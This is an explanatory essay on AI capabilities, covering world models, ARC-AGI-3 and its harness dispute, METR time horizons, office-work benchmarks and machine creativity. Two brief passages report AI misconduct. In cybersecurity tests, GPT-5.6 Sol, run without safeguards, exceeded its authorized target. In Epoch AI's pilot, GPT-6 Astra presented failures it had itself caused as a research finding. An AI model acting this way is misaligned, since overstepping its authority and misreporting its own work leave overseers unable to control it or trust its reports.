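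Researchers have since built robots that plan this way. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from internet video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It could pick up and move objects in places it had not seen, although people gave it the subgoals. In the related *RoboJEPA* (2026), the robot receives a picture of the desired result. It scores many possible action sequences by how close their predicted outcomes are to that picture, performs the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning with compact representations takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generates every pixel.

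When a model plans by predicting one step at a time, each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. In *Beyond the Next Step* (2026), a model of this kind succeeded in 36% of its longest tests in a simple two-room world, because its predictions drifted and never passed through the door. A model trained to predict over longer stretches succeeded in 68%, though that figure comes from the best of three planning methods.

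Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to develop world models at his own company, AMI, and regards large language models as a dead end. A language model that plans in text writes its steps one token at a time. Its design does not require it to predict the state after each step or compare several sequences before choosing one, although training may lead it to do both. LeCun's design separates prediction from choice, so the same world model can serve a new goal if only the cost function changes. This is why Goldfeder and colleagues expect world models to help machines do tasks they have never trained on. Video also contains information that people rarely write down, such as how a cup tips when pushed near the rim.

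These are good reasons to build world models for robots, but they don't show that a language model cannot form one. Since 2026 there has been a direct test of whether it can.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched its third benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark's 135 small games, called environments, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to six keys or click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game that allowed every key and click, the player would have 4,102 choices for each action and about 69 billion possible sequences of three actions.

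ARC Prize divides the work into four components. Exploration is acting to obtain information. Modelling is turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next. Goal-setting is working out which state to aim for. Planning and execution is finding a path to that state and correcting it when something unexpected happens. The first three supply what a classical planner receives at the start.

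To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. The baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI system that takes *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a maximum of 115%. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game, a system that matched the baseline on the first three levels and failed the rest would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

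Counting actions penalizes systems that win by trying everything. An early version of the benchmark was vulnerable to this approach. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learned nothing and kept a map of the states it had reached and the actions it had not yet tried. It solved a median of 30 of 52 levels, far more than the language models of the time.

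*ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the environments, which means that at least two of the ten testers solved each one. The average tester did much worse. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average score on the 25 public environments was 48%. The baseline is a demanding standard because it describes people who succeeded.

When ARC Prize launched the test, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' problems than the best classical planner, scored 0.4%. This is the clearest evidence that finding a plan from known rules is a different ability from discovering the rules, although the way ARC Prize ran the test also affected the results.

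### What went wrong in 160 runs

Soon afterwards, ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. AI systems compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

The most frequent failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one key rotated a container and another applied paint, but it never inferred that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy the target pattern. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions testing rules the game did not have.

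The third failure was winning a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions with a false world model, in which a click teleported its character. Winning reinforced that world model. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker because the model returned no reasoning in the standard test. ARC Prize took the model's explanations from separate runs in which it prompted the model to describe its thinking.

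OpenAI found another cause when it looked into the low scores of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

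Some of the failures may instead have come from difficulty perceiving the board. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the grid was given as rows of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. People take about 10. But Banwait ran each version only once, and OpenAI tripled its model's score without changing how the grid appeared. Perception is probably part of the explanation, but the evidence for lost memory is stronger.

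### GPT-6 and the dispute over harnesses

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only with one of two harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's memory features, which for GPT-6 keep the private reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for the amount of reasoning.

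| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and the maximum setting, GPT-6 used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

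GPT-6's notes are also evidence that a language model can build a world model in text. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make next. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs to find its way through a maze, fight guards, predict patrols and check its predictions against what happened. These programs separate prediction from choice, much as LeCun wants to do within the machine itself.

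OpenAI publicized the 99.9% score, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. Even that comparison shows a gain of about 55 percentage points in two months.

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that scores from specially engineered harnesses partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had recorded. In a less extreme case, a Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

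Retaining a model's reasoning is different, because everything the memory contains about the games came from the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses.

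Whether memory outside the model counts as part of the system's ability depends on what one means by the system. GPT-6 scored 99.9% with its memory, and its trained weights would not achieve that alone. But the human testers could remember what they had thought a minute earlier, and a test that erased their thoughts after every move would have been a poor measure of their intelligence. It therefore seems right to count a general-purpose memory as part of the system, as long as nobody has filled it with advice about the task. The Standard result measures how well a model decides what to write down when its notes are all it will have, which also matters. GPT-6 was much worse at that. Neither result shows whether a system can retain what it learned in a game after the game ends.

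A code interpreter is a harder case because it contains no knowledge of the games, but the human testers had neither one nor a notepad, so scores obtained with it are not fairly comparable with theirs. Code helps small models. ARC Prize reports that The Duck, which won the first milestone prize in the 2026 contest, plays by writing and running its own programs, and that its makers found hand-crafted tools made it play worse. It still scored only 1.21% on the hidden games. Banwait's system later reached 16.53% under the same limits of one graphics processor and nine hours, though it used a newer language model as well as better perception.

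By November several of the largest models had nearly perfect scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, including GPT-6.2 (100%), Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%). The leaderboard accepts results from either harness, and these probably come from the Provider Adapter, since GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% is far above anything it achieved with the Standard harness. Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which provide all the examples upfront, but 2.55% on the games, where it has to gather information itself.

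### Games that always obey their rules

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 is general AI. It acknowledges that the benchmark's main limit is that its environments are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one careful trial can be enough to learn what a key does. A closed-ended game has a fixed way to win, and the player learns at once when a level is complete. The game also does not change while the player thinks.

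The restaurant owner has none of these advantages. She can't replay a month to try a different menu, and someone else may rent the building while she plans the second branch.

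## Action in long tasks on computers and in the physical world

Suppose the restaurant owner signs the lease for her second branch. The oven arrives with the wrong plug, the cook she was counting on takes another job, and her business partner turns out to have wanted a café. Even with a good plan, she has to deal with mistakes, events she did not foresee, and goals that nobody has fully stated.

### How errors build up and how agents repair them

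Small errors build up in long tasks, as they do in long chains of reasoning. If any mistake ruins the task and mistakes are independent, an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable finishes it 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth also makes the tasks an agent can finish half the time about ten times as long, from 69 steps to 693.

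This assumes that the agent never corrects anything. If it makes an error on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those errors, its chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of error on each of 100 steps, repairing half its errors raises its success rate from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. But if checking also spoils one correct step in 200, the success rate drops to about 55%.

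To repair an error, an agent has to notice it and be able to undo it. Programming makes both easier, because a failed test reveals the error and the agent can restore an earlier version of the file. An agent that emails the wrong prices to every customer may see no sign of a problem and cannot take the emails back.

The agent also needs to remember what it has already tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, explains that summarizing a long session can lose the reason an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's coding tool therefore lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of the session.

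Persistence can also lead an agent to get around obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. OpenAI tested this with difficult or impossible cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Long games show how much the room for error matters. In Slay the Spire, a player builds a deck of cards over a long series of battles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests by the research group Epoch AI in which models played it unaided by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The hardest setting probably leaves less room to recover from a poor choice. Prior knowledge of the game may have helped the models, but GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of games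 at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out in 2026 and has an easier top difficulty.

### METR's time horizon

Steps are difficult to count outside games, because people may divide the same task into steps differently. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours to complete about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours.

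The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most of them, METR hires experienced professionals, gives them about the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For others it relies on experts' estimates. It normally runs each agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates success to the human time, *t*. The curve has the form

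*P*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is one hour. An agent can therefore have an impressive 50% horizon and still be reliable only on fairly short tasks.

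METR (2026) explained in January that an agent's time horizon is the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but they can run for much longer than their horizon. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that one run on its software benchmark MirrorCode lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The best model at the time solved 56% of the benchmark.

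METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. Its estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025 was about 2 hours 17 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5 that December, it was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

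The intervals are wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more. Including people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28% to 47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes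 are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's data also show that small random errors cannot fully explain failure. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in six out of six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Many failures must come from something about the particular task, such as a skill the model lacks, and trying again does not help with those.

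### Shorter horizons in everyday research

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because each one is self-contained and has a clear measure of success. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, without an experienced employee's background knowledge, could do in two hours. Agents did worse on the messier tasks even within METR's original set. Their performance also dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

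Internal data from AI companies suggest that the difference can be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used models' general benchmark scores to reconstruct a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September. He estimates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work and 177 times Google's, which implies actual 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

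The ratios are probably less meaningful than they look. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Naam also responds to an objection about impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of real requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. But the direction of the difference agrees with METR's findings about messy work.

### Tests of computer and office work

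Other benchmarks test work on computers directly. OSWorld gives an agent a virtual computer with ordinary programs, and the agent reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. It also reported scores on Agents' Last Exam, which it groups with computer use, and AutomationBench, which it groups with professional work.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
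|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | not given |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

The OSWorld figures include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra may have finished fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Speed matters because using a slow agent may be less useful than doing the job oneself. On AutomationBench, Astra scored more than double its predecessor's result, but still below 50%. The developer reported these figures for its own product, but rival models scored close enough on two of the tests to make the general level believable.

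Scores are somewhat higher in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, where agents use Google's office programs to do multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. Scores varied much more in a longer test. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour workdays, which required agents to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organization's rules without constant direction. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. Modest differences in reliability would produce such a spread if they built up over a long day, although the models probably differ in other ways too.

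### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers marked the work against a list of the qualities they would expect from an employee.

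The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The share of the job they could do may be smaller, because Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and the missing requirements may well have been the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

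Epoch AI tested six models again in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

This is strong evidence that the best models cannot yet replace an office worker, because the tasks were real and the graders knew what good work looked like. But it comes from one small research organization and covers only 11 tasks. Giving the models a single attempt without help was also harsh, since a new employee would normally show somebody a draft. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Its staff now partly automate that step.

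### Why scores fall when goals are vague

In Epoch AI's October test, the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that called for judgment, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. For one graphic, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer produced a simple one.

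METR found a similar divide. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR (2026) had called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

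This is partly because reinforcement learning depends on checkable results, and no program can check whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

Vague goals also make errors harder to repair because they are harder to detect. A program may crash when it has a bug, but a cluttered chart produces no error message, so an agent that cannot judge design has no basis for changing it. Failure to recognize errors lowers *r* in the formula above. GPT-6 Astra failed in this way in its pilot experiment, when it mistook its own error for a finding. If such failures are common, more time and more attempts will help much less with vague tasks than with programming.

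Missing information is another cause of failure. A restaurant owner might ask for "a better menu" when she means one that two cooks can manage on a Saturday night. An experienced manager would know this, but a newcomer would have to ask. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the result, and agents that can do this may avoid some failures on vague tasks. However, asking questions would not have saved the pilot experiment, because GPT-6 Astra did not identify anything to ask about.

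### Moravec's paradox and the coffee test

Many abilities that people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has highly refined perception and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these skills largely unconsciously. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

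The paradox has sharpened in some respects. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. Yet earlier in 2026, in the essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd still gave making a sandwich as an example of something AI could not do. Todd also said that the models of the time were worse than almost everyone at flying a drone and at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

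A shortage of training data is probably another reason for the gap. Language models learn from enormous amounts of existing text. Nobody has recorded a comparable amount of data on what a hand feels and does while opening a jar, so robotics companies have to collect much of their data by having people steer robots through tasks.

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed testing this kind of ability by having a robot enter an ordinary house it had never seen and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the machine, the coffee and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. An ordinary coffee machine makes coffee reliably, but only after a person has filled it and put a cup underneath. A robot that made coffee in a kitchen where it had practised for months would not demonstrate the ability either. The goal is clear and the difficulty comes from the unfamiliar house, so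 the task tests something different from Epoch AI's tasks.

Researchers now train robots with foundation models, large networks that learn from many kinds of data and serve many tasks. Many of these models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that a wheeled robot running its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. Training on more homes made it better in new ones. The world model V-JEPA 2 has also guided robots in unfamiliar places. These robots do more than repeat one movement in a factory. But a missed step matters less in tidying than in making coffee, because a robot that leaves a sock on the floor can still make the bed.

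Errors are also harder to repair in a house than on a computer. Software agents can save their work and try again, but a robot that drops a jug of milk has to deal with the spill, and the household may not let it practise. Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare because the houses, the objects and the amount of human help vary.

### Whether general AI needs a body

Many definitions of general AI leave out physical work. Todd describes one from Google DeepMind that covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, and another from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that covers nearly all the cognitive tasks people do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes much human work, including most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many. Gubrud's original idea of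 general AI was broader, since his examples included running a mine and flying an aircraft.

The best argument for leaving out physical skill is that we don't require it of people. Someone who is paralysed can be a brilliant physicist or run a company, and nobody would call her intelligence narrow. A robot's motors and batteries are also separate from its intelligence, so a better mechanical hand would not make the model controlling it more intelligent.

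But controlling a hand, unlike having one, is a cognitive ability by any ordinary definition, even though people do it without thinking. To pick up a glass, a system has to locate it, predict how it will move and decide how hard to grip. If a person can make coffee by operating a robot remotely, the hardware is good enough, and a model that fails with the same robot lacks some skill in perception or control. That failure seems relevant to whether the model is general.

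Some researchers argue that a mind needs a body to understand the world at all. On this view, people learn what "heavy" means by lifting things, and a system that has only read the word does not fully understand it. Language models make the strong version of this claim harder to defend, because they correctly answer many questions about physical objects without having touched any. GPT-6's performance on ARC-AGI-3 also shows that a system can learn from the results of its own actions in a simulated world. A weaker version of the claim is still plausible, because text and simulations leave out details that matter when a robot has to grip a wet glass.

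A reasonable standard would require a general AI to learn to use a body about as quickly as a person learns to use an unfamiliar tool, though it would not need to have a body of its own. A definition limited to computer work is still usable, but meeting it would not show that a system could replace a nurse or a plumber.

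## Creativity and ideas that are new and valuable

Competence does not require creativity, since a cook can follow every recipe perfectly and never invent a dish. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal aimed to understand both kinds of thinking, and the US government's 2016 research plan listed creativity among the abilities of general AI.

Most researchers start from the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, she calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. A random string of letters is almost certainly new but has no value. The sum of two twenty-digit numbers that nobody has added before is new and may be useful, but nobody is surprised that a calculator can find it. An idea can be valuable because it is useful, interesting or beautiful, so people may disagree about whether it is creative even when they know where it came from.

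"New" can mean new to the person or new in history. Suppose a cook who has never heard of gazpacho blends raw tomatoes, cucumber and garlic into a cold soup. The soup is new to her, although Spaniards have eaten it for centuries. New Art Examiner explains that Boden calls this kind of novelty P-creativity and considers it more relevant to understanding how creative thinking works. In a language model, P-creativity is hard to tell apart from recall, so an idea that is new in history is better evidence of creativity.

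### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) distinguishes three forms of creativity and argues that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, as when a composer writes a new fugue or a chess player finds a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For two thousand years, for example, mathematicians assumed that only one line through a given point can run parallel to another line. In the nineteenth century, some of them dropped this assumption and found new geometries, one of which Einstein later needed to describe gravity.

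The boundary between exploring within a set of rules and changing them depends on how one states the rules. If abandoning any habit counts as a transformation, most clever ideas are transformational. It makes more sense to reserve the word for changes that open up a new area of work, but then nobody can be sure a change qualifies until people have had time to use it.

### The Lovelace Test

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned this objection into a test. A program passes if it produces something that its designers cannot explain, even with full knowledge of the program and time to study it. The program must also be able to do it again, which rules out a hardware fault. Bringsjord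 and colleagues preferred this test to the Turing Test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, because they thought the Turing Test encouraged programmers to rely on tricks.

The Lovelace Test is a weak measure of creativity because it depends on what a system's designers can't explain. Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network's billions of numbers produce a particular answer, so a language model could pass by writing a dull limerick. If researchers later worked out how a model had found a brilliant proof, the same proof would no longer count as creative under the test. People's ideas do not become less creative when psychologists explain them. Examining what a system produced and which parts of it were already known is more informative.

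### How machines produce something new

A language model gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more probable. Suppose a model is finishing the sentence "Time is a ..." and, at a temperature of 1, gives "river" a probability of 70%, "thief" 25% and "ladder" 5%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become about 54%, 32% and 14%. "Ladder" is now almost three times as likely, but in a factual sentence a higher temperature would also make wrong words more likely. Randomness can produce new ideas but doesn't make them valuable, so something else has to select the good ones.

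In many of the most successful systems, a program does the selecting. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer programs in a loop that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it roughly as follows:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program, and an evaluator that can score any candidate.
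2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop repeats from step 2.

AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs, for instance by running several separate populations, because it could get stuck improving a mediocre idea if it kept only the best one. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), researchers tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and it improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36.

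The evaluator has to be very accurate because good ideas are rare. If one candidate in a thousand is good and a system generates 10,000, a perfect evaluator accepts only the 10 good ones. An evaluator that also accepts 5% of the bad ones accepts about 500 of them, so only about 2% of the candidates it accepts are good. Generating more candidates does not improve that percentage. A human expert reading research proposals may well be wrong more than 5% of the time, whereas a program that checks a proof almost never is.

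*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's goal as finding the program *p* with the highest score *V*(*p*). It concludes that such systems can make discoveries only in fields that have evaluators, a limit that also affects the training of reasoning models. A restaurant that scored new recipes only by cost and cooking time, for example, would favor cheap, quick dishes regardless of how they tasted.

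Even where an evaluator is possible, writing one takes thought. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not known they needed to state. Some of the creativity in the results therefore came from the experts.

### Studies of ideas without an automatic check

Psychologists often measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance between the words' meanings, so "cat, treaty, magma" scores higher than "cat, dog, hamster". *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the average person, and a higher temperature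 raised its score. But the more creative half of the people outscored every model on average.

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test also doesn't measure most of Boden's definition, because a list of unrelated nouns has no value to anyone. A program that picked words at random from a dictionary would score well.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI ideas that were meant to be useful. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote a research proposal, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale for novelty, they gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84.

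The advantage disappeared when people carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned proposals to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Reviewers can tell whether a proposal sounds new but have to guess whether it will work, and those guesses had evidently raised the AI's earlier scores. Current models are much stronger than the one in this study, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. The method is still right, because comparing ideas before anyone carries them out tests only how promising they sound.

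Models also repeat themselves. When Si and colleagues had their system generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Different models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Across a wider set of open-ended questions, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair.

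Repetition matters for any method that generates many candidates, because another copy of the same idea adds nothing. It may also make a society's ideas more alike, even if AI improves each person's work. If every restaurant owner in a city asks a chatbot for an original theme, each may get a decent suggestion that feels new to her, and several may end up using the same theme.

### The unit distance conjecture

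Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether machines can find ideas that no one has had before, and in 2026 AI systems solved several famous ones.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and found a good arrangement, a square grid. On a large grid with whole-number coordinates, a typical point has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 24 others at a distance of √325. Shrinking the grid until the chosen distance is one unit makes all those pairs count. With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

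In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by constructing sets with at least *n*^(1 + ε) unit distances, where ε is a fixed positive number. The conjecture said that no such ε existed, however small. In one simplified version of the proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people substantially improved the result within weeks.

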